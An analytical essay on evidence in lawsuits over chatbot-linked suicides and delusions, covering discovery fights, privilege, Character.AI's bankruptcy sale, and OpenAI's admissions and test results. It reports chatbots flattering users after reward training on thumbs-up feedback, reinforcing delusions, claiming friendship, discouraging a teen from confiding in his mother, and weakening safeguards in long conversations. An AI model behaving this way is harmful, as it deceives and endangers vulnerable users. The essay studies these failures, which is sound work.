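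The missing conversations could help either side, since they might show ChatGPT encouraging an attack or repeatedly telling Soelberg to see a doctor. A jury shouldn't assume they would hurt OpenAI's case just because the company withheld them. Adams never owned the account, and a company has good reasons not to give one person's chats to another's estate. The Lyons suit, on behalf of Soelberg's own estate, has a stronger claim to them. Because Judge Seeborg let that suit continue, both a state and a federal judge could order OpenAI to produce the conversations.

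Companies that store messages often resist discovery requests for them by citing the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts disclosure of users' communications. In December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, held that OpenAI had failed to show that the law applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, OpenAI will have one less reason to withhold a dead user's chats.

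### Why a feature test could be the best evidence

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the disputed design or an alternative, which largely avoids confounders. Suppose OpenAI gave a more flattering version of ChatGPT to one million users for two weeks and kept another million on the old one. OpenAI's published estimate is that about 0.15 per cent of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be 1,500 in each group. If the count was 1,650 with the flattering version and 1,500 with the old one, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100.

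Outside researchers could not easily match that. But the same test would be almost useless for detecting an effect on deaths. At the world's average suicide rate, three or four people in each group would die by suicide during the fortnight, and a rise to seven could easily be due to chance.

The signs could also mislead, because people may confide more in a friendlier chatbot. Users of the flattering version might disclose suicidal thoughts that users of the other version kept to themselves. An expert would want an outcome measured outside the conversation, such as through a survey or hospital records. A rise from 1,500 to 1,650 is a relative risk of 1.1, which gives only a 9 per cent probability that the flattery caused any one user's suicidal planning. Even if the test established general causation, a family could still need the chat log to prove causation in its own case.

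Meta's Project Mercury is the best-known internal study to emerge from a lawsuit of this kind. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of giving up Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to filings in the school districts' suits described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The Express Tribune reports that the study also covered Instagram.

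The filings allege that Meta stopped the work and withheld the results after deciding that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them. Staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. According to Firstpost, another employee asked whether Meta risked looking like the cigarette makers who had hidden evidence of harm.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects" and showed nothing about the platform's actual effects, according to Fast Company. The criticism is reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and then say that they do. But expectations may not explain the whole improvement, and Meta could have tried to find out with a better study.

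A jury would also want to know how many people took part and how Meta chose who gave up Facebook. Even a perfect version of the study would have measured a week of self-reported mood rather than illness. Nor would it have been the first such finding, since Hunt Allcott and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2020 in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported slightly better wellbeing (about 0.09 standard deviations). Mercury is therefore more useful as evidence of what Meta knew and did next than as proof that Facebook causes depression.

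The trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks has the same problem with expectations. A test of two chatbot versions can largely avoid it, because users need not know which one they have. Some feature tests can't avoid it, because users can see the change. For example, *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes how Meta began hiding the number of likes on posts in 2019 to relieve pressure on teenagers. A change in a chatbot's tone is usually harder to spot, though many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

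OpenAI's A/B tests may have recorded only whether people came back the next day. If so, the results could show that flattery brings people back but not that it harms them. Plaintiffs would have to ask for the list of which accounts received which version of the model, then measure the harm themselves in the stored conversations.

### When lawyers' advice stays secret

The privilege for legal advice doesn't cover underlying facts. OpenAI couldn't hide the results of an experiment by emailing them to its lawyers, although it could withhold the lawyers' view of what the results meant for a lawsuit.

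The crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege, which opened many of the tobacco companies' files, has also come up in a dispute over Meta's research. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's trial court ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers on findings about teenagers. She saw enough evidence that the advice was meant to limit the company's liability by obscuring those findings. Meta called the discussions routine. Williams was deciding whether the District's lawyers could see the messages, so her ruling didn't settle whether Meta had committed fraud or whether Instagram harms teenagers.

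A company can also lose the privilege by its own conduct in court. In the copyright litigation, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over the deletion of two collections of books. OpenAI's objection was still before Stein in January 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein upholds disovery of 20M ChatGPT chat logs of users* (2026), which describes the waiver as a bigger issue than the 20 million chats. OpenAI runs the same risk in the suits over deaths. If it told a jury that it released GPT-4o only after careful legal review, the families could argue that they were entitled to read the review.

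### From a lawyer's computer to the public

Lawyers usually receive a company's records under a protective order. The Lyons suit is pending in the Northern District of California, where federal judges presume that the court's model order is reasonable. eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order* (2026) describes how Magistrate Judge Peter Kang refused to change that order for suits against the gaming company Roblox, which wanted its own rules on putting confidential documents into AI tools.

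These orders make companies more willing to hand over documents, but they can also keep evidence from a victim's family. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read messages her 14-year-old son sent in the minutes before he died, but that she had not been allowed to. She said Character.AI claimed the messages were trade secrets. A system prompt might well be a trade secret, because a rival could copy it, but it is hard to see what a rival would gain from the boy's messages.

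Documents produced in discovery aren't public by default. They usually become public only when someone files them with the court, and the purpose of the filing affects how easily they can be sealed. In California's state courts, a judge must make specific findings before sealing evidence filed to support a motion for summary judgment. The rule doesn't apply to documents filed in a discovery dispute, so an internal study could be argued over for months and remain secret.

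Corley made her decision about the Stored Communications Act in a dispute over sealing. She is hearing suits over the February 2026 shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret, citing a continuing police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that the police had not asked for sealing and that the province opposed it.

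On 3 December Corley ordered the logs' release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content as well, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who had identified herself as a troubled minor are a central issue in the case. She found a blanket request especially inappropriate because the press had already published so much of the material. OpenAI may have more success keeping logs private in a case where they have never leaked.

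Publishing a dead user's messages can expose relatives and friends who never used ChatGPT. When lawyers file only excerpts, as they did with Project Mercury, the public sees the passages that help one side and may wait years for the rest.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

Character.AI and Google avoided a public trial by settling with Garcia and other families in January 2026. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts this with the social media companies, which were weeks from facing a jury. Unlike the K.G.M. trial, *Garcia* put no evidence before the public and produced no verdict. Protective orders commonly require lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents when a case ends, so the next family may have to request the same records again.

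By the time discovery reaches a company's records, they may belong to someone else. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, the same month the court finally dismissed Garcia's case. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private suits against a company. States can generally keep enforcing their own laws, so Kentucky's suit need not stop, but collecting money is much harder.

Character.AI put its users' chats up for sale along with the business, and forty-two attorneys general objected. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. It included conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges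 on moving chats without further consent* that the company's privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed.

A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash and that a court hearing is due in December. Character.AI says the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer.

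That protects children's privacy, but future suits over harm to children would need their records. If the old company erases them as it winds down, nobody will be able to check what its characters told its youngest users. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, notes that nobody has established whether the company still has Sewell Setzer's chats or whether it trained its models on them.

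Jones wants the court to delay the sale while it investigates where the data came from. He points to earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to do this in 2022 over a weight-loss app for children. Destroying the models would stop a company profiting from the data, but it would also make it impossible to test how they behaved. The bankruptcy court could keep testing possible by having an independent custodian hold one sealed copy for litigation.

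### What regulators can demand

The FTC can get a company's records without filing a lawsuit. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions for a study, even if it suspects none of them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta. It asked how they tested for harm before and after release and how they made money from user engagement. When it investigates a particular company, it can also demand documents and sworn testimony.

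The FTC can put the same questions to seven companies at once, so it could compare how often their chatbots fail. The Raines can question only the companies they sued. But the law limits what the FTC can publish about a company's confidential business information, and families have no automatic right to the answers. The FTC's questions also concern risks to users in general, so its files may contain little about why one person died.

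Companies can contest regulators' demands too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about Tumbler Ridge, and in October 2026 the company asked a court there to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Does fear of discovery discourage safety research?

A company that studies whether its chatbot harms people creates documents that a plaintiff may read to a jury, so its lawyers might reasonably prefer that nobody run the study. Meta's decision to stop Project Mercury is consistent with that motive, although Meta says it stopped because of flaws in the study's methods.

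Ignorance is generally considered a poor defence, because in a claim over missing warnings a company can be liable for risks it should have known about. *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a commentary by J. Nathan Matias and Jonathon Penney, who treat both deliberately avoiding research and ignoring its results as possible evidence of negligence. A company that finds a problem and fixes it can use its research records to show that it took care. Research can also clear a product, as the EAGLES trial largely did for Chantix.

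This reply works less well for uncertain findings. Suppose OpenAI's staff raise 200 concerns about a new model and one turns out to be right. A jury will see the email that raised it enlarged on a screen, and pointing to the other 199 may seem like making excuses. Staff who expect this may raise their concerns by telephone. It is also harder to prove that a company should have known about a risk than to produce a memo showing that it did, so a company can still benefit from not looking for risks.

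Safety changes made after a harm can also become evidence in some courts. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove that a product was defective, to avoid discouraging such improvements. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. Lawyers in the San Francisco cases could therefore try to show a jury the safeguards OpenAI added after Adam Raine's death, while those in the Lyons suit probably couldn't use them to prove a defect.

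Keeping internal research secret from courts would remove the deterrent to doing it, but would hide the best evidence on causation from the people who need it. A legal duty to run certain tests, like the FDA's order for the EAGLES trial, would be a better remedy because a company could no longer protect itself by not running them.

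## What the records show about how the models behaved

A company's admission about one version of a model may be weak evidence of how the version in a lawsuit behaved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why an update to GPT-4o made it flatter people heavily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because of the flattery. But Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update, and Allan Brooks, according to his complaint from Tech Justice Law, became delusional in May, after OpenAI had restored an earlier version.

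### How strong the evidence is

Company admissions are the strongest public evidence, because a company rarely invents faults in its own product. But it chooses which faults to describe, and documents produced in discovery can reveal the ones it left out. Chat log excerpts quoted in a complaint are good evidence of what the model wrote at that moment, if the full log confirms them, but not of how it usually behaved. The Tumbler Ridge logs, due for release on 8 December, will be important new evidence.

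Bare allegations are the weakest evidence. Lawyers often introduce them with the phrase "on information and belief", which means they have reason to believe something but can't yet prove it. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the Raines, filed in October 2025, uses the phrase for its claim that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024.

The Raines' lawyers quote Sam Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had "probably" talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. That is close to the 1,400 or so weekly suicides expected among 800 million users if ChatGPT had no effect. The estimate can look like an admission, but Altman probably based it on general suicide rates rather than OpenAI's logs.

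| Alleged behaviour of ChatGPT | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and agreeing with users | OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update and its later test scores | Admission |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | OpenAI's statement of August 2025 | Admission |
| Carrying a theme between conversations | OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made flattery worse; the Raines' account of what ChatGPT stored about Adam | Partial admission; allegation |
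| Claiming feelings or friendship | Replies to Adam and to other users | Quoted logs |
| Carrying on after detecting danger | OpenAI's published rules; the Raines' count of flagged messages | Admission about the rules; allegation about the flags |

### How a model learns to flatter

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them, and adjusting it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If a man asks whether he should remortgage his house to build a perpetual-motion machine, one reply might explain why the machine can't work and another might call the idea visionary. If such users tend to press thumbs-up on the second reply, training makes the model slightly more likely to flatter everyone, even though no engineer intended it.

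OpenAI thinks the new score weakened another score that had been limiting sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the new model was slightly off, but users in an A/B test liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called that decision "the wrong call".

This is good evidence that OpenAI was careless with the April update. The Raines' lawyers read too much into it when they quote OpenAI's remark that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as though the remark described the model Adam used. They would need other evidence that earlier versions had the same fault.

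Brooks is in a better position because of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own test on a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (lower is better). GPT-4o's score was still nearly three times as high as its successor's, months after the withdrawal. This suggests that OpenAI could make a less flattering chatbot by August 2025, but not that it had one ready in May.

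In early A/B tests with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy was less common in GPT-5's replies than in GPT-4o's, by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. The plaintiffs could use the account lists from those tests to compare the outcomes of users given GPT-5 with those of users given GPT-4o.

### Why long conversations are harder

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In it, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a crisis line when someone first expresses suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates those safeguards many messages later.

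One likely reason is that a model writes each reply by continuing the text it has been given. At the start, that text is mostly OpenAI's standing instructions. After 300 messages, it is mostly the user's words and the model's earlier replies, so the model becomes more likely to match the established tone. Developers have also tended to test safety with short exchanges.

*DelusionEval* tested the effect of conversation length using real logs from people who had become delusional. With another 350 earlier messages in its context, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. Length still had an effect after the study controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly in the conversation, so the chatbot copying its own earlier replies can't be the whole explanation.

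The Raines' lawyers also rely on OpenAI's test results. They say GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on avoiding self-harm instructions when OpenAI asked one question at a time, but 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. The drop shows that the first test was too easy, but because OpenAI also deliberately made the second set of questions harder, we can't tell how much of the difference came from longer conversations.

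The lawyers treat the August statement as proof that OpenAI knew about a dangerous flaw, but elsewhere in the complaint they call its explanation about conversation length a "distraction". There they mainly argue that OpenAI had removed a rule against discussing self-harm, and they say ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. The two theories require different remedies. If length was the problem, OpenAI could have limited long conversations, but that would not have helped with a bad first reply.

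### Memory and claims of feeling

ChatGPT's memory feature saves details about a user and adds them to later conversations. If it has saved a note that a man feels nobody understands him, that note can be included in a new chat about his holiday. The Raines allege that the feature was on by default and that it recorded Adam's age, 16, and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence that it does so generally.

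A model can retain information about a person's mood without taking earlier signs of danger into account. In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI explained that a later request might look harmless without them. It reported that safe responses rose by 39 per cent in its tests of suicide and self-harm across several conversations, but it did not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 40 to 56 per cent or from 65 to 90 per cent.

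Some of ChatGPT's alleged replies to Adam presented it as a person who cared about him. In one reply his parents quote, it told him it had seen his darkest thoughts and was "Still your friend". Models learn from human writing, in which anyone who says "I" usually has feelings, and developers often train them to sound warm. Models can also treat a conversation as fiction when the user doesn't. In a *DelusionEval* test, the model Qwen reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that it could be alive within the story.

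Moore and colleagues found that chatbots declared romantic interest or described themselves as sentient much more often in longer conversations. Such statements may keep people talking, but people who talk longer may also be more likely to prompt them.

### Changed rules and shortened testing

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour, now called the Model Spec, so anyone can check the Raines' quotations from them. The 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI issued new rules under which ChatGPT "should not change or quit the conversation" when the subject was mental health. In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its published list of disallowed content, as TIME also reports, and covered it under a heading about taking extra care.

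The family's lawyers describe this as removing suicide safeguards twice. *News Alert* (2025), their press summary, omits that the 2024 rules also required ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources. According to the complaint itself, the 2025 rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The 2022 rule may also not have covered a boy who said he felt hopeless and wasn't asking for anything.

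OpenAI's rules help explain why ChatGPT kept talking to Adam, but not its alleged reply that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain. If the full log confirms that reply, the family could make the simpler argument that the model failed to follow those rules.

A flat refusal might not have been safer either, since it could have left Adam alone with his thoughts. The clinicians whose open letter the family cites recommended instead that ChatGPT say it isn't human and direct the person to a crisis line or someone they trust.

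The claim about shortened testing relies mostly on press reports and remarks by former staff. The Raines allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's release forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google launch, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Even if that is true, more time might not have exposed the behaviour they complain about, because OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy a year later. OpenAI had also made several major updates to GPT-4o by the time Adam died, so he wasn't using the version it had tested that week.

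### The automated flags in *Raine*

OpenAI's moderation software estimates how likely a message is to contain self-harm content. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, of which 181 scored above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. They say flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI never stopped any of the conversations.

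The complaint presents these scores as OpenAI's own records but doesn't explain how the lawyers got them. Fortune reported the total of 377 the day after the family sued, before discovery could have produced any records. OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation software, so the lawyers may have run Adam's saved messages through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show what the software could have detected, but not what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. The original scores should settle this if OpenAI kept them.

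Some of the lawyers' other figures seem inconsistent. Their press summary says that in April Adam had 300 chats a day, 17 per cent of them containing self-harm language. At that rate, he would have had about 510 such chats in ten days, more than the software allegedly flagged in seven months. The lawyers may have used a broader definition of self-harm language, or 300 may have been the total for his busiest day.

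According to OpenAI documentation that they also cite, the software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. This figure is weak evidence that the software catches such content, because OpenAI estimates that only 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Software that never flagged anything would therefore be right about 99.95 per cent of messages.

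The family alleges that the last photograph Adam uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk. This supports a claim that the software was defective, but it weakens the claim that OpenAI detected the danger that night and ignored it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it sometimes failed to block content because its software underestimated the content's severity. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers examined conversations in which users planned to harm others, but that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

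OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, so the public may eventually be able to check both sides' quotations.

### What is known about Character.AI

The evidence about Character.AI is thinner and consists mainly of allegations and quoted conversations. Megan Garcia's allegations about her son are the best known. Two other families alleged that the service had exposed their children to sexual and self-harm content, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. The January 2026 settlement contained no admission that any of this was true.

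Character.AI's product is role-play, so a character that professes love may be working as intended. Its replies depend on the underlying model and on the description someone wrote for the character, so an expert would need both to explain them.

The risk scores offered for sale with Character.AI users' chats mean that the company detected some signs of danger, but they don't show how it responded. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. A company can take such a step to avoid lawsuits without accepting that its product caused harm.

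### Tests with simulated users

Independent researchers can test chatbots without waiting for discovery in a lawsuit. A study by the research institute RAND Corporation examined how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answered questions about suicide (Fortune, August 2025). The chatbots generally avoided giving specific instructions but were inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still lead to harm.

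Single questions can't show how a chatbot behaves as a delusion develops. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) therefore uses 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, half with the danger stated openly and half with it only implied. Every model gets the same script, which makes the comparison fair, but the imaginary user never reacts to the replies. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses another model to play 30 invented people, each with and without a delusion. These simulated users can react, but perhaps not as an ill person would. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) warns that every reply may look harmless even when the conversation as a whole shows someone becoming psychotic.

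*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT across more than 1,000 turns. GPT-5 reinforced delusions less and referred people to outside help more appropriately, but it was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

*DelusionEval* gives more detailed figures, using 589 excerpts from 18 people's real conversations. The researchers gave each model the conversation up to a user's message, collected its reply, and had another model label the reply.

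| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Helping with self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original logs, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |

These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. That choice also helps explain why GPT-4o did better when retested. If you reroll only dice that have just shown a six, most won't show another. The fair measure of progress is therefore the fall from 50.3 to 15.6 per cent, not from 86.2.

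GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0 per cent in the original logs. But progress has not been steady. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released before GPT-4o, produced delusional content in only 32.3 per cent of its replies. The families could cite that model as evidence that a safer design already existed. OpenAI could answer that GPT-4 Turbo discouraged harm in only 13.2 per cent of replies, so it was probably worse in that respect.

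OpenAI's own test results were similarly uneven. On difficult self-harm conversations, four successive versions of ChatGPT's fast model, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, scored 0.836, 0.936, 0.884 and 0.878 (higher is better). All four versions came after the harm in the first eight suits, so the scores are not direct evidence about GPT-4o.

### Replaying a logged conversation

An expert in a lawsuit could apply the *DelusionEval* method to one person's chat log. A model's output is partly random, so the expert would have the original model answer a disputed message several hundred times, then do the same with an altered model. Clinicians who didn't know which model had produced each reply would judge which replies were dangerous.

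Suppose the original model gives a dangerous reply 48 times in 400, or 12 per cent, and the altered one 4 times, or 1 per cent. If the user reached 30 similar moments, and each reply were independent of the others, the chance of at least one dangerous reply would be:

Original model: 1 − 0.88³⁰ = 98%

Altered model: 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

The altered design would be much safer but would still fail about one in four such users. If the original model gave a dangerous reply only once in 400 attempts, OpenAI could call the logged reply a fluke. The family could answer that a product with hundreds of millions of users will regularly produce such flukes.

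The expert can test the effect of memory by deleting the stored notes. Testing the effect of the thumbs-up score is much harder, because someone would have to train a new version of the model without it. That would be expensive and could change other behaviour too.

The expert needs the exact original version because a model's name can cover several products. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and the flattering version of April 2025 lasted only a few days. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that results for the same named model differed over time and between ChatGPT and the interface developers use. *DelusionEval* suggests that missing instructions, memories or versions may also have contributed to GPT-4o's better performance when it was tested again. A replay without them could make the original product look safer than it was.

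Replaying the log measures the model's tendencies but not how the user would have reacted to different replies, because the log contains only the user's answers to the original ones. Another model could play the user, but that would show how an imitation of that person responds. The expert should also start some replays early in the log, because an altered model that starts at message 900 is continuing a conversation it might never have helped to create.

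### The conversations nobody sued over

The public logs come from people who sued or said a chatbot had harmed them, and lawyers chose many of the excerpts. At one point in the Raines' complaint, the lawyers replace ChatGPT's reply with a note that it initially resisted and provided crisis resources. That summary may be accurate, but a jury would need the actual reply to judge how hard ChatGPT resisted. OpenAI's summaries need the same scrutiny. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances, but OpenAI has its own reasons for choosing which ones to add.

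Research samples have similar problems. Brooks helped connect Moore and colleagues with participants, and *DelusionEval*, which OpenAI helped fund, reuses the participants' logs. Lawyers on both sides are likely to ask about these connections, though neither makes the results wrong.

Even complete logs from every plaintiff wouldn't show how often ChatGPT responds badly. Suppose it gave dangerous replies to 1,000 suicidal users. That would be half of the suicidal users who talked to it if there were 2,000, but one in 200 if there were 200,000. The lawsuits could look identical in either case. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and says its October 2025 changes cut unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide by 65 per cent, but it didn't publish the rate before or after.

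A random sample of users could supply the missing figure. An independent expert could draw 2,000 people whom OpenAI's software had flagged for suicide risk in a given month, and 20,000 whom it hadn't flagged, to find any at-risk users it had missed. Clinicians would read several months of each person's conversations without knowing who had later come to harm or sued. If 5 per cent of the flagged users had received a dangerous reply, a sample of 2,000 would estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. The expert could then check whether the replies in Adam's log were typical of how the same version responded to other people in danger.

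Researchers would also need records from outside OpenAI to learn whether those replies affected anyone, because a user who stops logging in may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.
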